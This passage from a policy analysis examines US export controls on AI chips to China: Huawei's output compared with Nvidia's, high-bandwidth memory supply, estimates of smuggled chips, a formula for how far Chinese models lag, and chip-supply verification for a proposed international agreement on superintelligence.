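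The index is a crude measure of the ability to build advanced weapons, because it gives steel and population as much weight as military spending. The Soviet Union also chose to spend its money elsewhere. In 1987 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, claimed that American bombers had forced it to invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in air defence. Iraq is stronger evidence that money alone is not enough, because its costly nuclear programme of the 1980s enriched almost no uranium.

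## What the comparison suggests for AI chips and computing power

Developers train a leading AI model on tens of thousands of specialised chips and need many more to serve it to users. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. The United States has denied China the most powerful of these chips since October 2022. It has since extended the denial to the memory inside the chips, more of the tools that make them and, in November 2026, the use of chips in other countries.

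An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die does the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and feed it to the die. If the memory is too slow, the logic die sits idle. To make its own AI chips, China needs a factory that can print fine transistors, a supply of HBM and a company that can join the logic die to the memory.

### From chip sales to rented computing power

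The October 2022 rule covered chips above certain performance levels, and the US Commerce Department tightened it a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the department began to require a licence for them too. Washington lifted this restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports itself.

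Something similar happened with the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip. The Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let China buy it. In *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, Crawford (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. The next month, the departing Biden administration issued a rule that would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips and controlled some model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

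Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, generally legally, until a new rule restricted this on 19 November 2026. According to a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already serve such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that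 it wants to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At half their top speed, 760 H100s could train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, in about two months. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025.

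### The nearest precedents

Finished AI chips most resemble the computers of the 1990s. In both cases the holder restricts a product by its performance while the best version keeps improving. The rival can also link many weaker machines, as India did to build its PARAM supercomputer. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, connects 384 of its Ascend chips in one system, compared with 72 chips in a standard Nvidia rack, and plans a system of 8,192. The larger system will have the same weakness as 1990s clusters, because data travelling between distant chips must share links that may be congested.

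The comparison with computers fails in two respects. Ordinary desktops soon overtook the restricted computers, whereas leading AI chips still cost tens of thousands of dollars each. And India could import the processors for PARAM, while Huawei faces restrictions on memory and chipmaking tools as well as on finished chips.

Chipmaking tools and the skill to use them are closer to the jet-engine case. A chip factory, like a turbine-blade foundry, has to scrap defective parts. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect rate where 70 percent of small phone chips work, only 12 percent of the largest AI dies would. But China's engine makers could import even their most complex machines, and its chipmakers cannot. Chipmakers also see the results of a change within months, whereas some engine faults appear only after years in service. This faster feedback should help China make a given chip sooner, but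 Nvidia's designs improve much faster than fighter engines do.

Algorithms and model weights resemble encryption software because anyone can copy them almost for free. Washington could cut off access to Anthropic's two best models in June 2026 because the company ran them itself. No government can do that to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. But unlike the encryption program PGP, which ran on home computers and stayed useful for years, a leading AI model needs expensive chips and falls behind within months. The rival, China, is also now the one giving software away. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba lead in open-weight models.

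Renting chips abroad has no close counterpart among the earlier cases. A buyer keeps a machine after the seller's government bans further sales, but a customer loses rented computing power as soon as the data centre ends the contract. The November rule could therefore reduce China's computing power faster than a ban on sales would.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Researchers compare AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a chip's speed. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the two companies.

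| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit operations per second, leading chip on sale in 2026 | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |

Huawei is producing less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year, a gap of about 26-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 26-fold growth takes about 3.6 years, so Huawei's output is three to four years behind Nvidia's.

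Chip quality gives a similar figure. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first to come close to an Nvidia chip that arrived in late 2024. Before then, the performance ratio between the two companies' best chips may grow from about 7 now to 17.5 next year. Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, can fit roughly twice as many transistors in a given area as the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Nvidia also plans to start stacking logic dies in 2028, two years before Huawei does so in its AI chips.

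These comparisons probably make Huawei look stronger than it is, because its software is less mature and uses less of each chip's capacity. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's.

Many Ascend chips also contain foreign parts. Analysts who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei evaded export controls by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company. Chinese firms also bought some 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, before the restrictions took effect.

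Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese companies can make, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

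The forecast for 2030 is less bleak for Huawei. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The percentage of Nvidia's 2030 output would be even lower if Nvidia keeps growing. All these figures come from models with many uncertain inputs, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were substantially wrong.

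In the table, the hold time starts in 2022 for AI chips and in 2024 for HBM. The Ascend 960, due in 2027, should roughly equal the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic if Huawei doubles its chips' performance as planned.

| Technology | Finish line | Year | Years from start of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip of H100 class | First success | not reached by December 2026; Huawei plans 2027 | at least 4; planned 5 |
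| AI chips generally | Parity with Nvidia | not reached; unlikely by 2030 | at least 4; forecast at least 8 |
| HBM | First success | by 2026 | at most 2 |
| HBM | Parity | not reached; two generations behind | at least 2 |

China got working HBM quickly partly because its largest memory maker, CXMT, already made ordinary memory, which HBM consists of.

### Smuggled chips and each side's share

Chinese companies also have many smuggled Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first counted the chips reported as smuggled in court cases and news stories, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised this to about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent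 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The range is wide mainly because no one knows how much smuggling goes undetected, but other evidence confirms that the trade is substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted chips to China, including through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

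Even with smuggled chips, China has a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Chinese companies had just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The two estimates are roughly consistent if the lower one leaves out smuggled chips, which make up another 3 percent of the world total.

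Smuggled chips were about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone had almost as much as China's total. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site.

### How models can lag by months when chips lag by years

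Chinese models have stayed much closer to the leaders than Chinese chips have. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent.

The size of the gap depends on the task. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of whether models could exploit 41 flaws in a piece of software. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the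 program, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20 cases.

Chinese developers can keep up because they do not have to wait for Chinese chips. They have trained models on Nvidia chips that they bought legally, rented abroad or got from smugglers. They also need far fewer chips to train one good model than the United States has in total. A company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could do dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4's, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

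Improvements in algorithms shorten the lag further. Suppose both sides increase their computing power g times a year, and better algorithms, which both can use, make each chip e times as productive every year. If the leader trains with R times as much computing power as the follower, the follower's lag in years is

lag = log R / log (g × e)

The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, and the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. With R = 7, g = 3 and no progress in algorithms (e = 1), the lag is 21 months. If better algorithms also triple the value of each chip every year (e = 3), the lag falls to 11 months. If Chinese developers also devote twice as large a share of their computing power to training as American developers do, R falls to 3.5 and the lag to 7 months, which is the average lag that Epoch AI found. The last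 two assumptions are illustrative, but Chinese developers may well be able to use a larger share of their chips for training because they have fewer paying customers to serve. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

The formula also shows why cutting China's computing power may have a modest effect on the lag. In this example, halving China's computing power adds less than four months. The leader could still train more models, run them for more users and do more experiments, none of which appears in a comparison of each side's best model.

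The formula leaves out distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a stronger one. Distillation transfers some of the stronger model's abilities without the computing power used to develop them, but OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that this is partly why the Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. The new limits on overseas chips could delay the release into 2027.

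Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' unnamed sources. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. Yearly releases would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model came just as close to the American leaders on its release day. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports the same double pressure on other Chinese developers. The seven-month average comes from a period when they could distil American models and rent American chips more easily, so it may be too low as a forecast.

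### Quantity, efficiency and help from AI

A rival could get much of what it wanted from a single bomb test or supercomputer, but a country gains much less from one good AI chip. With more chips, it can train larger models, try more ideas and run more AI agents. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training and half for serving users. If Huawei matches the H100 next year, how many of those chips it can make will matter more than when it makes the first one.

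Efficiency gains let a country do more with the chips it has. On the same Nvidia rack, one software package produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second for each processor, and another produced 9,228. Z.AI says its GLM-5.4, released in November 2026 with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. Such gains weaken denial most when its aim is to prevent a particular use, such as designing a weapon or finding software flaws, because that use requires fewer and fewer chips. They do less to close the gap between China and the United States, since American companies can adopt better software too. Some gains also come from hardware. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6 times. Epoch AI's measure of capacity includes memory and the links between chips, which improve most in the newest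 systems, the ones China has the most trouble getting.

AI could also speed up the engineering of chips and chipmaking tools. Chinese engineers can use open-weight models, which have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. These models could help China make a chip as good as the H100 sooner. But China would reach parity with Nvidia sooner only if its engineers gained more from AI than Nvidia's did, and Nvidia's engineers have better models and more computing power to run them. No one has measured how many years AI saves in either country.

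### Whether the controls work or backfire

The shortage of chips in China is the best evidence that the controls work. IFP, a think tank in Washington, argues that Huawei can't meet demand because controls on chipmaking equipment limit its output. Epoch AI says Chinese developers still choose foreign chips when they can get them, and describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

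The Council on Foreign Relations warns that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. This fits Epoch AI's figures. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would equal more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. The Council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That looks too pessimistic, because on Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output this year, a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's 2026 production. A hundredfold increase would leave Huawei near half only if it were limited to Chinese HBM.

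Critics argue that the controls help create the industry they are meant to hold back. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by the AI model host Hugging Face, reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train some. It suggests this could eventually move the centre of the world's AI industry from the United States to China. Epoch AI also sees a way for Huawei to catch up in software. Developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have a reason to find and fix faults in Huawei's software, and what they learn can improve its next chip.

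China's response to the H20 and H200 supports part of this argument. When Washington offered to allow sales again, Beijing limited purchases, apparently to protect the market for domestic chips. Demand for machines that bond stacked chips has grown too. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of such machines, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. The export controls don't cover most die-bonding tools, which probably encouraged Huawei to bet on stacking.

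But China made EUV lithography a national goal in 2015, years before the chip controls, so it would have tried to build a chip industry anyway. IFP also expects Beijing to keep restricting American chips in critical infrastructure, which would guarantee Huawei some customers even if Washington lifted its export controls. The controls have probably sped up China's effort, as they seem to have done for immersion lithography, but we can't tell by how many years.

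The evidence that controls reduce China's computing power now is much stronger than the evidence about when China will become self-sufficient. Controls can reduce computing power now and also speed up self-sufficiency. A government that expects AI to matter most in the next five years has good reason to accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the late 2030s in exchange for a large lead today. The same controls are riskier for a government that cares mainly about the late 2030s.

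### Agreements that depend on a concentrated supply

Some proposed international agreements would use the chip supply to check that countries keep their promises. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts one for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement aims to stop anyone from developing AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks until developers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

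Inspectors can check these limits because large training runs need many specialised chips, and few companies make them. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, locate existing ones and ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden group poses little threat. A hidden group of 10,000 H100s could train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, in five days.

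This makes verification much harder than denial. Holding Huawei to 4 percent of Nvidia's output is a success for export controls, but it still leaves 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough for 88 such groups. Inspectors would also have to find the smuggled chips, and Epoch AI's low and high estimates of these differ by 1.3 million.

Such an agreement could survive China building its own chip industry, because China would be one of its two leading members. Today inspectors could track most of the supply of AI chips through ASML, TSMC and the three companies that make most of the world's HBM. Once China can supply its own factories, inspectors would need access to those factories too, and China would have less reason to accept inspections in return for foreign chips. A third country that built its own supply chain and stayed outside the agreement would be a more serious problem.

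If the forecasts for Chinese EUV machines are right, the most advanced chips could depend on ASML for another 11 to 18 years. That may be shorter than the agreement has to last, and Huawei already makes useful AI chips without EUV. Better algorithms also make any fixed limit on training less restrictive each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms too, though it is harder to monitor than a chip factory. They would station inspectors with the chips at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that report how a chip is used.

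Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely the supply chain is to become less concentrated. The stock of chips is also growing quickly. If it keeps tripling each year, inspectors who start two years later will have nine times as much computing power to find.
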